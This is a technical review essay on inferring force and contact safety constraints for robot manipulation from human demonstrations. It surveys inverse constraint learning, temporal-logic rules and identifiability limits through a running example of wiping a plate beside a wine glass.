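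The claim that no unsafe data is needed applies only to learning the constraint. To score the five robots, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on the additional 200,000 steps, after filtering those steps with the learned constraint. A real kitchen robot would need another way to turn the constraint into behaviour.

The method also relies heavily on the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with one learned by a network, violations for the Ant with a joint limit rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per thousand steps. Training the network to match the slope of the reward as well as its value reduced violations to 67.0. This correction requires the true slope, which is unlikely to be known for a person who weighs speed against tiredness and a clean plate.

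For contact, the learned model may be the harder problem. All the experiments were simulated, and the constrained quantities were positions, speeds and joint angles. The noise was also large. When the expert's action was zero, about three in five of the altered actions ended at the motor's limit. The network must then predict motions unlike any in its data. If nobody touched the glass in a demonstration, the network has no examples of a glass tipping or pushing back, and will probably predict that the arm passes straight through. That may be enough to mark the shortcut as forbidden, since the shortcut still looks faster. But it doesn't show how hard a touch the glass could withstand, and the result would be the same for a heavy iron pan in the same place.

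## Contact that must be kept and contact that must be limited

A route the demonstrator avoided can show that the glass is off limits, but she touches the plate on purpose. Suppose a force/torque sensor sits between her hand and the cloth while she wipes the plate in one straight stroke. It reads zero until the cloth touches the plate, then 8 to 9 newtons into the plate and about 2 newtons along it.

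Researchers would use the word "constraint" for three different things behind these numbers. The plate's surface stops the cloth from moving down, which produces the contact force and determines its direction. The task requires at least 8 newtons, because the plate stays dirty below that. The demonstrator may also have decided not to exceed 9 newtons to protect the plate, although she could easily press with 50. We can distinguish these constraints by what would happen if the arm tried to break each one.

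| Constraint | On the plate | If the arm tries to break it | What it says about force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed by the objects | The cloth cannot pass through the plate | The plate pushes back | Its direction |
| Required by the task | The cloth must press with at least 8 newtons | The plate stays dirty | A minimum while wiping |
| Chosen by the person | The cloth should press with no more than 9 newtons | The plate gets clean, but may crack | A maximum |

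The literature often mixes these kinds of constraint. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues define safety through a single list of constraints that includes joint and torque limits, friction cones (the forces a contact can carry without slipping) and contact-force envelopes. The list doesn't separate limits set by physics, such as friction cones, from limits that someone has to choose, such as force envelopes. Only the required and chosen kinds are contact constraints that a robot can respect or ignore. A method that learns "constraints from demonstrations" may therefore have nothing to do with harmful contact.

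### Working out what the objects impose

A hand that moves along an arc may be opening a hinged door or drawing a circle in the air. The positions are the same, but only the door exerts a force on the hand. Subramani, Zinn and Gleicher (2018), in *Inferring geometric constraints in human demonstrations*, fitted the geometry to positions alone, then used measured forces to tell such cases apart. Subramani, Hagenow and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Constraint Inference Using Pose and Wrench Measurements*, used force in the fitting too.

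They compare each stretch of contact with eight geometric models. These include a point on a plane (a pen on paper), a flat object on a plane (an eraser on a whiteboard), a slide in one direction (a drawer) and a rotation about an axis (a door). Some models leave the object's orientation free, because an object can turn in the grip. Each model consists of equations for the permitted positions and, following from them, the forces and moments that the constraint can exert:

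$$\Phi(\mathbf r,\mathbf q;\alpha)=0,\qquad \mathbf F_r=-\Phi_{\mathbf r}^{\top}\lambda,\qquad \mathbf N_r=-\Phi_{\pi}^{\top}\lambda$$

Here **r** and **q** are the object's position and orientation, and α stands for the unknown parameters, such as the height and tilt of a plane. The force and moment equations come from the principle of virtual work. Without friction, a plate does no work on a cloth that slides along it, so the plate's force has no component along any movement it permits and must point straight out of the surface. The subscripted Φ terms give the force's direction, and the multipliers λ give its size. Unlike the multipliers in the KKT conditions, which are rates at which a reward would rise, these represent physical forces.

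Real plates have friction, so the method subtracts any force along the direction of motion. Suppose the cloth slides to the right, and the plate pushes it up with 8 newtons and back with 2. Subtracting the backward force leaves 8 newtons straight up. A straight stroke alone does not determine the plate's tilt, because many planes contain the same line. But a level plate would account for all of the upward force, while a plate tilted by 20 degrees about that line would leave 8 × sin 20°, or 2.7 newtons, unexplained. The method chooses the parameters that minimize the position errors and these unexplained forces over the whole stretch.

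Subramani and colleagues tested this on real contact by having nine participants handle test objects with tongs fitted with force/torque sensors and motion-capture markers. Adding the wrench considerably reduced the data needed to identify constraints that leave a lot of freedom, such as a point on a plane. In one participant's recording, a fifth of a second of data was enough to find a plane that positions alone got wrong. The wrench didn't help with a drawer, because the method treats force along the drawer's only free direction as friction and the rails can exert any force across it, so any measured wrench fits.

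The wrench also helped identify the type of constraint. Positions alone gave the right model in 52% of cases, partly because every circle lies in a plane, so a hinge can look like a flat surface. A penalty on more general models raised this to 73%, and using the wrench raised it to 87%. These figures exclude cases that Subramani and colleagues discarded by hand because the fitted parameters did not match the real object. In a more natural test, participants slid a cup under an espresso machine, opened a drawer and closed a lever. The system correctly identified 37 of 48 constraints, but no robot then repeated the task.

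Force recordings are not always available or informative. In *Teaching contact-rich tasks from visual demonstrations by constraint extraction*, Hegeler, Rozzi and colleagues (2023) fitted similar models to video alone. They reasoned that human motion is noisy and not very stiff, so a surface or hinge is probably guiding any highly repeatable path. The robot uses the fitted geometry to predict which direction a force will come from, then compares the prediction with its own sensor readings. They tested the approach on real cabling and raking tasks. Because video does not record force, the force the robot should apply is set separately.

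Li and Brock (2026) point out in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* that practised people often touch things so lightly that a recording contains too little force data. Their robot replays a single demonstration and pushes sideways halfway through each movement in contact. If something blocks the push, the motion is following a slot; otherwise, it is sliding on a surface. With some human corrections, the resulting policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven real tasks, including door locks and furniture assembly. *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026) also relies on geometry. It breaks a task into screw-like motions, which combine sliding and turning, so that a robot can complete an unfinished demonstration or learn to lock something from seeing it unlocked.

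Probing determines the geometry by making contacts that no person demonstrated, and these contacts need their own force limit. Li and Brock set this limit by hand, using 5 and 10 newtons in a test where the arm approached a door lock. Either limit is reasonable for a lock, but a sideways push of only a third of a newton would tip the wine glass.

This geometry doesn't provide a safety limit, because λ can take any size. Subramani and colleagues also divide the unexplained force by the total force when they compare models, so the score measures only direction. With the plate tilted by 20 degrees, the error is 0.34 whether the person presses with 8 newtons or 80. This makes sense for finding a plane, but it removes the force's magnitude, which is needed to set a force limit. They say that knowing the constraint helps a robot apply safe levels of force against it, but the safe level has to be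 determined some other way.

The geometry is also no evidence of what the demonstrator wants, because she could not have pushed the cloth through the plate even if she had tried.

### Using the demonstrated force for control

A robot can use the inferred geometry through hybrid force/position control, a scheme from the early 1980s. An engineer chooses three perpendicular axes and whether the robot controls position or force along each. On a flat plate, the robot follows a path along the two axes in the surface and regulates force along the axis pointing into it. Stirring in a bowl is harder because the wall curves, so the force soon has components along all three fixed axes. If the robot controls force along all of them, it can't control its motion along any.

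Conkey and Hermans (2018), in *Learning Task Constraints from Demonstration for Hybrid Force/Position Control*, solved this by turning the axes so that one always points in the direction of the demonstrated force. The robot controls force only along that axis. A person guides the arm by hand, and the method fits one smooth curve to the direction of the measured force and another to its size. They tested this on a real Baxter robot. On sandpaper, the learned axis pointed mainly into the surface but leaned slightly in the direction of travel, because the demonstrator had been pushing against friction. The arm followed its path much more closely than when the force axis stayed vertical. In the bowl, control with fixed axes became unpredictable, so they could not safely complete the comparison.

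The learned curve for force size is a target. If the target is 8 newtons, the controller corrects 4 newtons and 12 newtons equally. The curve doesn't show that 4 newtons leaves dirt while 12 may be harmless, or that 30 would crack the plate. The controller doesn't need this information to reproduce the demonstrated force, but without it the curve can't serve as a force limit.

Treating force as a target can be dangerous if the arm touches the wrong object. Conkey and Hermans want the robot to cope with a table that is higher than expected, so they assume that an early contact is the intended one. The arm stops, moves its goal to that point and gradually builds up to the demonstrated force. If it met the rim of the wine glass on the way down to the plate, it would treat the glass as the plate and start increasing the force towards 8 newtons. They acknowledge that a wrist sensor alone can't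 distinguish intended from unintended contact, and suggest adding vision or touch.

More recent work has made force targets more flexible. *Force2Act* (2026) fits several force laws to demonstrations and selects one according to the kind of contact. In one task, the robot wipes ink off a bottle, which requires sustained pressure, but pressing too hard pushes the bottle away. When only one law was allowed per kind of contact, the robot had to use the same pressing level for every sliding task, and most wiping trials failed. The fitted law has to keep the force between the minimum that removes the ink and the maximum the bottle can take without moving away, but it does so without identifying either limit.

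Robot evaluations also differ in whether they compare forces with a target or a limit. According to the review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), some studies check whether a robot's average force stays close to the expert's, while others count a trial as failed if the force exceeds a threshold. Like a budget on total force, an average can hide a spike. If the arm wipes at 8.5 newtons but spends 1% of the time at 40, its average is 8.8 newtons, well within the demonstrator's range.

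### Learning which contact the task requires

A constraint that requires contact usually has to refer to time. The cloth should press on the plate while wiping it, but not before it gets there. A rule applied to each moment separately can't require the cloth to keep pressing once it has touched the plate. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) introduces inverse logic-constraint learning, which infers time-dependent rules from demonstrations.

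They write each rule in temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. The smallest building block compares one quantity with a threshold, such as "contact force > 7.5". The words "and", "or" and "not" combine these blocks, and further operators place them in time:

- **Always** (□) means that a condition holds from now to the end of the run, and **eventually** (◇) that it holds at some point.
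- **Next** (○) refers to the following time step.
- **Until** (𝒰) means that one condition holds up to the moment when another becomes true, which must happen.
- **Release** (ℛ) works like "until" with the order reversed. In *A* ℛ *B*, condition *B* must hold up to and including the moment when *A* becomes true. If *A* never becomes true, *B* must hold to the end.

The formula's structure and thresholds are both unknown. For any run, the method can calculate a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For "always above 7.5 newtons", a run whose lowest force is 8 newtons has a robustness of 0.5.

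Like Anwar and colleagues' training, the method alternates between a constraint and a policy. One step looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies but earlier policies violate. The other trains a new policy under that formula. The score of a formula φ is

$$\text{score}(\phi)=\frac{\text{policy runs that violate }\phi}{\text{all policy runs so far}}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every demonstration satisfies }\phi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

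Suppose that, in every kitchen demonstration, the force is zero at first, stays between 8 and 9 newtons once the cloth has landed, and is still there when the recording ends. The known reward favours touching the plate but charges for effort, so ten runs of the first policy all touch it with just 1 newton. Four candidate formulas would score as follows:

| Candidate | Do all demonstrations satisfy it? | Policy runs that violate it | Score |
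|---|---|---|---|
| The force is always above 7.5 newtons | No, the cloth starts in the air | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| From first touch on, the force stays above 2 newtons | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| From first touch on, the force stays above 7.5 newtons | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| The force is always below 9.5 newtons | Yes | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The thresholds of 2 and 7.5 newtons score equally well, so one search isn't enough. If the method picks 2 newtons, the next policy will press with just over 2 newtons. The method then adds those runs to its collection, and only a higher threshold can reject them. Alternating between searching for a threshold and training a policy pushes the minimum up towards the force the demonstrators used.

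The maximum of 9.5 newtons scores zero, and more rounds don't raise its score. Pressing harder takes effort and brings no benefit, so no policy ever does it. Adding the maximum to a good formula would lengthen it without raising its score. Cho and colleagues penalise length, so their search would favour the formula without the maximum.

There are too many possible formulas to check them all. For the wiping task, the state has nine quantities, and the simplest patterns alone give 702 starting formulas. The method starts with a subset of these and uses a genetic algorithm that treats each formula as a tree. The algorithm selects high-scoring trees and creates new ones by swapping branches between two trees, replacing or deleting parts, or inserting an operator. Another search finds the best thresholds for each tree. The process stops when a formula accepts all demonstrations and rejects all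 policy runs, or after four or five rounds.

Training a policy to satisfy such a formula is difficult because whether an action is acceptable depends on what happened before. Cho and colleagues convert the formula into a small state machine that tracks progress, for instance whether the cloth has landed yet, and add its current stage to the robot's state. They also spread the penalty for a violation over the whole run, since a violation often becomes clear only at the end, and they adjust the penalty's weight during training instead of fixing it in advance. After the last round, the method picks the formula whose policy acts most like the expert in the demonstrated states.

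### What the wiping and peg experiments found

In the wiping task, a simulated roller had to move along the ground from a start point to a goal. Cho and colleagues provided 100 demonstrations that obeyed a formula they had written themselves, so they could compare the learned formula with the true one. The learned formula was:

$$\Box\, f_c>1.661\ \ \mathcal R\ \ \big(f_c<0.062\ \ \mathcal U\ \ (-0.076<x_A<0.099)\big)$$

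Here *f*_c is the contact force and *x*_A is the roller's horizontal distance from the start point. The roller must stay off the ground until it reaches a narrow strip around the start. It must start pressing there and keep pressing with more than 1.661 units of force until the end of the run. The true formula has a different structure but nearly the same meaning, with 1.6 as the minimum force and 0.05 as the threshold for contact. The learned minimum is about 4% too high, a small conservative error. Taken literally, both formulas also allow the roller to wait at the start without ever pressing, because "release" doesn't require its first condition to come true, but the reward for reaching the goal discourages this.

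The minimum force and the ban on early contact were both learnable because they are active constraints, meaning that the demonstrations could have earned more reward without them. Leaving aside progress towards the goal, the roller earns 2 points per step for contact and loses 0.2 times the square of the force. A very light touch therefore earns almost 2 points per step, while pressing with a force of 1.6 earns about 1.5. The demonstrations earned about half a point less per step than a light touch would have, which makes sense only if something required the roller to press harder. Touching the ground sooner would also have earned more.

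That early ban limits force only during the approach, by forbidding contact. The formula contains no maximum force for wiping, and the experiment could not have revealed one. Pressing harder than necessary already lowers the reward, so a maximum would not have been active. To recover one, Cho and colleagues would have needed a task in which extra force raises the reward.

The second contact task was to put a thin peg into a shallow hole with a gripper, again in simulation with 100 demonstrations. Once the peg has tilted by more than about 35 degrees, its edge must stay against the hole, and one jaw must support it until it is nearly flat. The learned formula came within 0.2 degrees of the tilt threshold and exactly matched the distance that counts as contact with the hole. But the 22 quantities in the state included no forces. The peg counts as touching the hole whenever its edge is within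 a set distance of it, so the rule would not distinguish a gentle touch from a hard jam.

Cho and colleagues compared their method with five others, including the likelihood method of Anwar and colleagues. Three learn constraints on each state and action separately, and two learn rewards from demonstrations. The new method violated the true formulas least often in all the training environments, which also included two navigation tasks. The likelihood method and one other earned high rewards on wiping and the peg by largely ignoring the constraints.

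The differences were larger when new policies had to apply the learned constraints in unfamiliar settings, such as wavy ground or holes tilted by up to 90 degrees (training used tilts of at most 10). Every other method violated the true formula in more than 85.9% of runs, except Hier-AIRL, which learns rewards at several levels of a task. It rarely broke the wiping rule, partly because its roller often got stuck at the start.

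The new method also had trouble with the peg, violating the true formula in 63.3% of runs with unfamiliar holes. This measure counts a run as a violation even if the peg loses contact for a single time step, and the average size of the violations was very small. Cho and colleagues also blame the policy training, which can allow some violations if they increase reward. In a separate check, they took one learned formula per task and tested only runs that satisfied it. The true formula was violated in 11.2% of these runs for the peg and in none for wiping. The learned formulas were therefore fairly accurate, and much of the remaining problem was probably getting a policy to obey them.

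They then used the peg rule from simulation on a real Panda arm with holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees. The arm inserted the peg in all three cases and kept it in stable contact with the hole. This is evidence that a rule about required contact can transfer to real objects, but they report no violation rate for these trials. For each hole, the arm needed four hours and up to 10,000 steps of real interaction to learn a policy. A peg and a block can withstand that much trial and error, but a wine glass probably couldn't, and the rule doesn't specify how gently the arm should practise.

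### Has anyone recovered the force limit itself?

Work from 2025 and 2026 that recovers a maximum force from demonstrations, as opposed to a force to imitate, appears to be very rare. The clearest example is a single formula in a paper about a different problem. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, built a system that decides when a vision-language-action policy should refuse to act. To train it, they had to label actions as safe or unsafe, so they set a force limit for each of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks:

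$$\text{limit}=\max\big(50\ \text{N},\ \ p_{99}+10\ \text{N}\big)$$

*p*₉₉ is the 99th percentile of the peak forces, taking one peak from each demonstration. With 50 demonstrations per task, this is close to the highest force in any of them. Limits from 25 demonstrations were within 8% of those from 50, but five demonstrations were not enough.

Singh and colleagues introduced the formula because a fixed limit of 50 newtons classified normal behaviour as unsafe, including 92% of the demonstrations with a packet of butter. Switching to separate limits reduced the overall violation rate from 45% to 8.6% without changing the robot's behaviour. This is a correction rather than just a looser standard only if the demonstrated forces were acceptable, which the formula assumes.

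There is some reason to doubt the individual limits. The limit for butter is 260 newtons, roughly the weight of 26 kilograms, which would flatten a real packet. A simulator shows damage to the butter only if someone has modelled it. For cream cheese, chocolate pudding and orange juice, the demonstrated forces were so low that the limit is the 50 newtons that Singh and colleagues had chosen by hand.

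The formula also differs from inverse constraint learning in that it depends only on how much force the demonstrators used, not on whether they could have done better by using more. For the kitchen demonstrations, where force peaked at 9 newtons, it would give a limit of 50 newtons. Because each limit covers a whole task, the arm could press on the wine glass as hard as on the plate.

In other recent work, an engineer or a fixed rule sets the limit. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) sets it at 30 newtons for all its contact-sensitive simulated tasks and stops a trial after three consecutive readings above that. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) shrinks the limit on each axis once a real arm touches something, using a deterministic rule based on commanded and measured force. People can also adjust a force limit by giving feedback on what the robot does, which is another kind of evidence.

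*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) gives the policy a force limit as an input. The policy learned to adjust how far it advances when that limit changes. A version without this input could still complete the insertion, but did not adapt enough to meet a tighter limit. Its safety score could improve when the researchers relaxed the limit, but only because they judged the same motion more leniently. A policy that responds to its limit could also use a limit learned from people, if a method could provide one.

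## What demonstrations cannot settle

More demonstrations usually narrow down the possible constraints, but some ambiguities would remain however many were collected. A constraint is identifiable if enough evidence would rule out every alternative. Suppose the person at the counter wipes the plate a thousand times and always settles at 9 newtons. The robot can then be confident that she stops at 9 newtons, but it does not know why, and what it should do with the next plate depends on the reason.

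Most of the relevant mathematics comes from research on robots that cross grids or avoid obstacles, and the experiments on real robot arms constrained positions and angles. Only argument supports applying any of this work to the force on a plate.

### A preference can look like a limit

Here are two explanations for the 9 newtons:

1. Her reward for pressing with force *F* is −(*F* − 15)², and she respects a force limit of 9 newtons. She would like to press with 15, but the limit stops her. The reward's slope at 9 newtons is 12, so the limit's KKT multiplier is also 12.
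2. Her reward is −(*F* − 9)², and there is no limit. Perhaps pressing harder tires her more than it helps.

Both predict exactly 9 newtons on every run. They are also closely related algebraically:

$$-(F-15)^2-12\,(F-9)\;=\;-(F-9)^2-36$$

The left side is the first reward minus a penalty of 12 for each newton above the limit. The right side is the second reward minus a constant, which doesn't affect her choice. The second explanation is therefore the first with the limit replaced by a fixed penalty per newton. Other pairs fit too, since she might prefer any force *P* above 9 newtons, with a limit at 9 and a multiplier of 2(*P* − 9).

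The explanations only come apart when the task changes:

| Situation | Prefers 15 N, limit of 9 N | Prefers 9 N, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| The same plate | 9 N | 9 N |
| Dried egg on the plate raises the preferred force by 6 N | 9 N | 15 N |
| A steel pan without a force limit replaces the plate | 15 N | 9 N |

If the limit is real but the robot has learned only a preference, it will make a permissive error, pressing on the plate with 15 newtons as soon as it encounters dried egg. If there is no limit but the robot has learned one, it will leave the egg on a plate that could have withstood the extra force.

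*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the constraint and wants to find the reward. Its smallest example has one state and two actions, which we can think of as a gentle and a firm stroke. The gentle stroke earns a reward of 0 and the firm stroke earns 2, and the demonstrator also gets a bonus for varying her actions. Without a constraint, she would choose the firm stroke 88% of the time. The constraint allows it at most 75% of the time, so she chooses it exactly that often.

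An observer who doesn't know about the constraint would conclude that the firm stroke is worth about 1.1 more than the gentle one, because without a constraint that difference produces firm strokes 75% of the time. If the observer knows about the constraint, they can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because a difference of 2 or 20 would lead to the same behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this happens whenever a constraint is active. With this type of bonus for variety, the rewards that fit the behaviour are all those of the form

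$$r=r_0+u+\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\xi_i\,c_i,\qquad \xi_i\ge 0$$

Here *r*₀ is a reward that would explain the behaviour without any constraint. The term *u*, which is present even without constraints, stands for changes that cancel out over a run and so never affect what the demonstrator does. The last term comes from the constraints and allows the observer to add any non-negative multiple of the cost *c* of each active constraint. On the plate, adding 12 times the force turns the second reward into the first, apart from a constant. An active constraint therefore has a detectable effect on the behaviour, but it also makes the reward harder to determine.

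This matters for transfer to new settings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a learned reward is guaranteed to predict the right behaviour under slightly different dynamics and all possible limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Demonstrations in a single setting can't ensure this if the observer considers every reward possible. The observer has to rule out some rewards beforehand, and it is enough if no combination of the remaining ones can reproduce *u* or the constraint's cost. For the plate, this would mean ruling out in advance that she dislikes effort in proportion to force. Checking the condition also requires knowing the constraint, which a robot in the kitchen would have to learn.

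One experiment used a grid of 36 cells with two zones, each of which the agent could occupy only about 2% of the time. The observer received the demonstrator's exact behaviour, so there was no shortage of data. When the observer ignored the constraints but could assign a reward to any cell, the learned policy fell only 0.01 short of the best possible score in the original setting, but 0.59 short once the constraints were lifted. When the observer took the constraints into account and could place rewards only on the 20 border cells, the shortfall was practically zero in both settings.

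A similar problem arises if one knows the reward but learns the constraint as a penalty. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, tried this with two demonstrated routes around a square obstacle. A penalty of 0.15 for each time step inside the obstacle was enough to reproduce both routes, but from other starting points the best route under that penalty could go straight through the obstacle. When they learned a hard constraint from the same two routes, they recovered the obstacle exactly, and new routes stayed outside it. They could do this only because they assumed they knew what the demonstrator wanted.

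### Learning the reward where no limit applies

A limit is often active during only part of a demonstration. The other parts then reveal the reward, which helps to reveal the limit. Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024) turned this idea into a two-stage method in *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of squares of the robot's positions, speeds and control inputs, with unknown weights.

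1. They divide each demonstration into overlapping windows of three time steps and estimate the weights separately in each window.
2. Windows without an active unknown constraint should give similar weights. A statistical test picks out windows whose weights differ markedly, since an unknown constraint is probably active there.
3. They fit one set of weights to all the other windows.
4. They then keep these weights fixed and use the KKT conditions on the whole demonstration to find the constraints.

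They tested how much the weights matter by simulating eight scenes in which a moving point had to avoid one to three unknown obstacles. They gave the last step slightly wrong weights, raising one and lowering another by the same amount. The weights on positions and speeds add up to 1, so an error of 0.005 is half a percent of the total. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the learned and true obstacles divided by their combined area.

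| Weights used to find the constraints | Scenes solved within 10 minutes | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 8 of 8 | 0.99 |
| First weight too high by 0.001 | 6 of 8 | 0.87 |
| First weight too low by 0.001 | 4 of 8 | 0.74 |
| First weight too high by 0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.49 |
| First weight too high by 0.02 | 1 of 8 | 0.24 |
| Weights learned in the first stage | 8 of 8 | 0.99 |

The learned weights worked as well as the true ones, while even small errors in the weights made the results considerably worse. Anyone who guesses the weights by hand is likely to be off by more than half a percent. But the simulated demonstrations were perfect solutions for a reward of exactly the form the method assumes. The result shows that the method works under those assumptions, and the errors in the table suggest that it could fail badly if they are wrong.

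Chaubey and colleagues also had a person guide a real Franka Panda arm by hand to tip a ball out of a cup into a bucket. The constraint was on the cup's sideways position and angle, not on force. The statistical test wrongly flagged many windows in which the person had moved inefficiently, but enough good windows remained across the demonstrations for the method to find the constraint the researchers considered correct.

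The method would also have trouble with the plate. If the person presses with 9 newtons throughout the stroke, the only windows without an active limit are those where she lowers and lifts the cloth. From those windows, the method could learn how quickly she likes to move the cloth but not how hard she would like to press.

A plate with different kinds of dirt would help an observer tell whether the demonstrator is limiting her force. Say she uses 5 newtons on dust and 7.5 on sauce, which is one and a half times as hard to remove. If the pattern continued, she would use 15 newtons on dried egg, which is three times as hard to remove as dust. If she stops at 9, the observer could infer a limit. But that inference assumes the pattern holds for dirt twice as hard to remove as the sauce. If dried egg comes off only after soaking, pressing harder would achieve little, and she might stop at 9 newtons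 even if she had no limit.

### Limits that never affected the demonstration

As in the earlier KKT example, an inactive limit doesn't affect the demonstrations. If the demonstrator gains nothing by pressing harder than 9 newtons, every limit from 9 newtons upward fits equally well, and another thousand demonstrations of the same task wouldn't narrow the range. That requires a task in which she would benefit from using more force.

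Demonstrations reveal only part of what is forbidden. In their 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues ask which states an observer could prove unsafe, meaning that every constraint consistent with the evidence forbids them. They divide the space into cells and assume nothing about the shape of the forbidden region. If the robot can move at most a distance Δ in one time step, every provably unsafe state lies within Δ of the region's boundary. If the recordings are continuous in time, only states on the boundary itself can be proved unsafe.

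Demonstrations cannot show that the middle of a forbidden region is unsafe, because any route there has to cross the region's outer layer first. Forbidding the outer layer is enough to explain why the demonstrator did not take such a route, even if the middle is safe.

Suppose the force limit is 9 newtons and the force can rise by at most 2 newtons per time step. By this result, demonstrations could at best prove that forces between 9 and 11 newtons are forbidden, but not that 30 newtons is. To conclude that 30 newtons is also forbidden, we have to assume that pressing harder never makes contact safer. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not come from the demonstrations.

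One can build such an assumption into the method by specifying the form of the constraint, such as *F* ≤ θ, and learning only θ. Chou and colleagues prove that an observer can then learn at most what the outer layer and the assumed form jointly imply. For a force limit, this includes that every force above 11 newtons is unacceptable. The form also implies that if 9 newtons is acceptable, so is 5, even if nobody ever pressed with 5. If the cells are instead treated as independent, only the demonstrated cells count as safe.

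*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) applies the same idea to a seven-jointed arm, a quadrotor and a planar pushing task. The method fails if the assumed form of the constraint is wrong. For example, a gripper can break a wine glass by squeezing too hard or drop it by squeezing too gently, so a single upper limit can't describe the acceptable forces.

Chou and colleagues illustrate what remains unknown with a 5-by-5 grid that contains a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, 2²⁵ constraints (about 34 million) are possible. The demonstrator takes the shortest permitted route between two points.

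| Demonstrations | Constraints left if one uses only the demonstrated routes | Constraints left if one also uses the shorter routes not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The untaken routes are very informative, but they cannot distinguish the last three constraints. These constraints differ only in two cells, and no choice of start and goal produces a shorter untaken route that tests one cell without the other, so more demonstrations would not help.

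A demonstrator's goal also determines what she can reveal. If she wants the shortest path and carries the cloth straight past a row of wine glasses, her path is no evidence about the glasses, however close it runs, because she had no reason to leave a straight line. Chou and colleagues found the same lack of evidence along the long straight edges of their obstacles.

A robot can usually prove only a fraction of the unsafe states to be unsafe. If it avoids only those, it will make permissive errors by entering other unsafe states. If it instead enters only states it can prove safe, it will make conservative errors by avoiding some safe ones.

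### Several tasks under one limit

Different tasks can distinguish a limit from a preference, and a limit that has no effect in one task may constrain the person in another. Suppose an observer knows that a person would prefer to use 5 newtons to clean off dust, 12 for grease and 20 for burnt sugar. If the person uses 5, 9 and 9 on the same plate, a limit of 9 newtons explains all three forces.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a general method for this. One of their examples is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is serving food or clearing the table. They assume that the observer knows the reward for each task and that the dynamics and the constraint are the same in all of them. Training then alternates between two steps:

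1. For each task, a policy learns to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. The method considers only constraints that all the demonstrators satisfied. Among these, it looks for one that the learned policies violate as much as possible, taking all tasks together.

Pooling demonstrations from several tasks makes the inferred constraint less strict. With wiping demonstrations alone, the method might forbid contact with a bowl that the person never touched. If she moves the bowl in another task, the method can no longer forbid touching it.

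Kim and colleagues first prove a guarantee for a single task. After enough rounds, at least one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint only slightly more than the demonstrator does. The guarantee covers only behaviour in that task, so it can hold even if the learned constraint is wrong elsewhere. They call exact recovery of the constraint "a red herring" on realistic problems because it requires such strong assumptions.

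A robot that moves on to new tasks needs more than this guarantee. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint up to scale. The condition requires as many different optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs. Each demonstrator must be one who could have obtained more reward without the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others.

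Even a crude description of the kitchen with 10 levels of force, 4 objects and 3 actions (press harder, hold, ease off) has 120 combinations, so it would take 120 suitable tasks. Dusting a plate with 5 newtons would not count, because the limit is inactive there. A constraint with only one unknown number needs far fewer tasks, but someone has to know its form.

In simulated control tasks, Kim and colleagues sometimes recovered the true constraint when they restricted its form. With neural networks, the learned policies matched the demonstrators in safety and reward, but policies can do this even if the inferred constraint is wrong. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses their multi-task method as a step towards a safety filter for robots.

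Lindner and colleagues proposed an alternative that doesn't require the rewards. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that it treats a policy as safe only if its average behaviour is a mixture of the demonstrated behaviours. If the demonstrators' average force ranged from 5 to 9 newtons, an average of 10 would be forbidden even on a plate that could easily withstand it. This removes the ambiguity by always choosing the strictest answer. Kim and colleagues object that such a robot can only replay what it has seen and may do very badly on a new task.

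Other researchers pool tasks to learn rewards. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) looks for a reward that captures desired behaviour common to all tasks. But if the shared part is really a limit, treating it as a reward lets a large enough gain elsewhere outweigh it. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a few common components make up the rewards of all tasks. Under that assumption, no single task has to cover every state, as long as the tasks together are varied enough. The experiments used synthetic environments. The method does not learn constraints, but it might help with the first half of the problem, finding out what people want.

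All of this depends on the tasks having the same limit. Suppose the observer combines demonstrations on a plate, where the person stops at 9 newtons, with others on a steel pan, where she uses 15. A single limit that allows all the demonstrations must be at least 15 newtons, which is too much for the plate. Pooling demonstrations from tasks with different limits therefore tends to produce the loosest limit. To avoid this, the observer needs to know that the limit depends on the object.

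### Which quantity does the limit apply to?

Suppose the person wipes dried egg off the plate with a cloth, although a steel scraper next to her would be faster. An observer concludes that something about using the scraper is unacceptable. The table is based on the assumption that the force stays constant during each contact.

| Contact | Peak force | Pressure | Impulse | Object touching the plate |
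|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated: cloth, 40 cm², 2 seconds | 9 N | 2.25 kPa | 18 N·s | Cloth |
| Avoided: scraper, 0.5 cm², 2 seconds | 12 N | 240 kPa | 24 N·s | Steel |
| New: cloth, 40 cm², 1 second | 14 N | 3.5 kPa | 14 N·s | Cloth |
| New: scraper, 0.5 cm², 2 seconds | 5 N | 100 kPa | 10 N·s | Steel |

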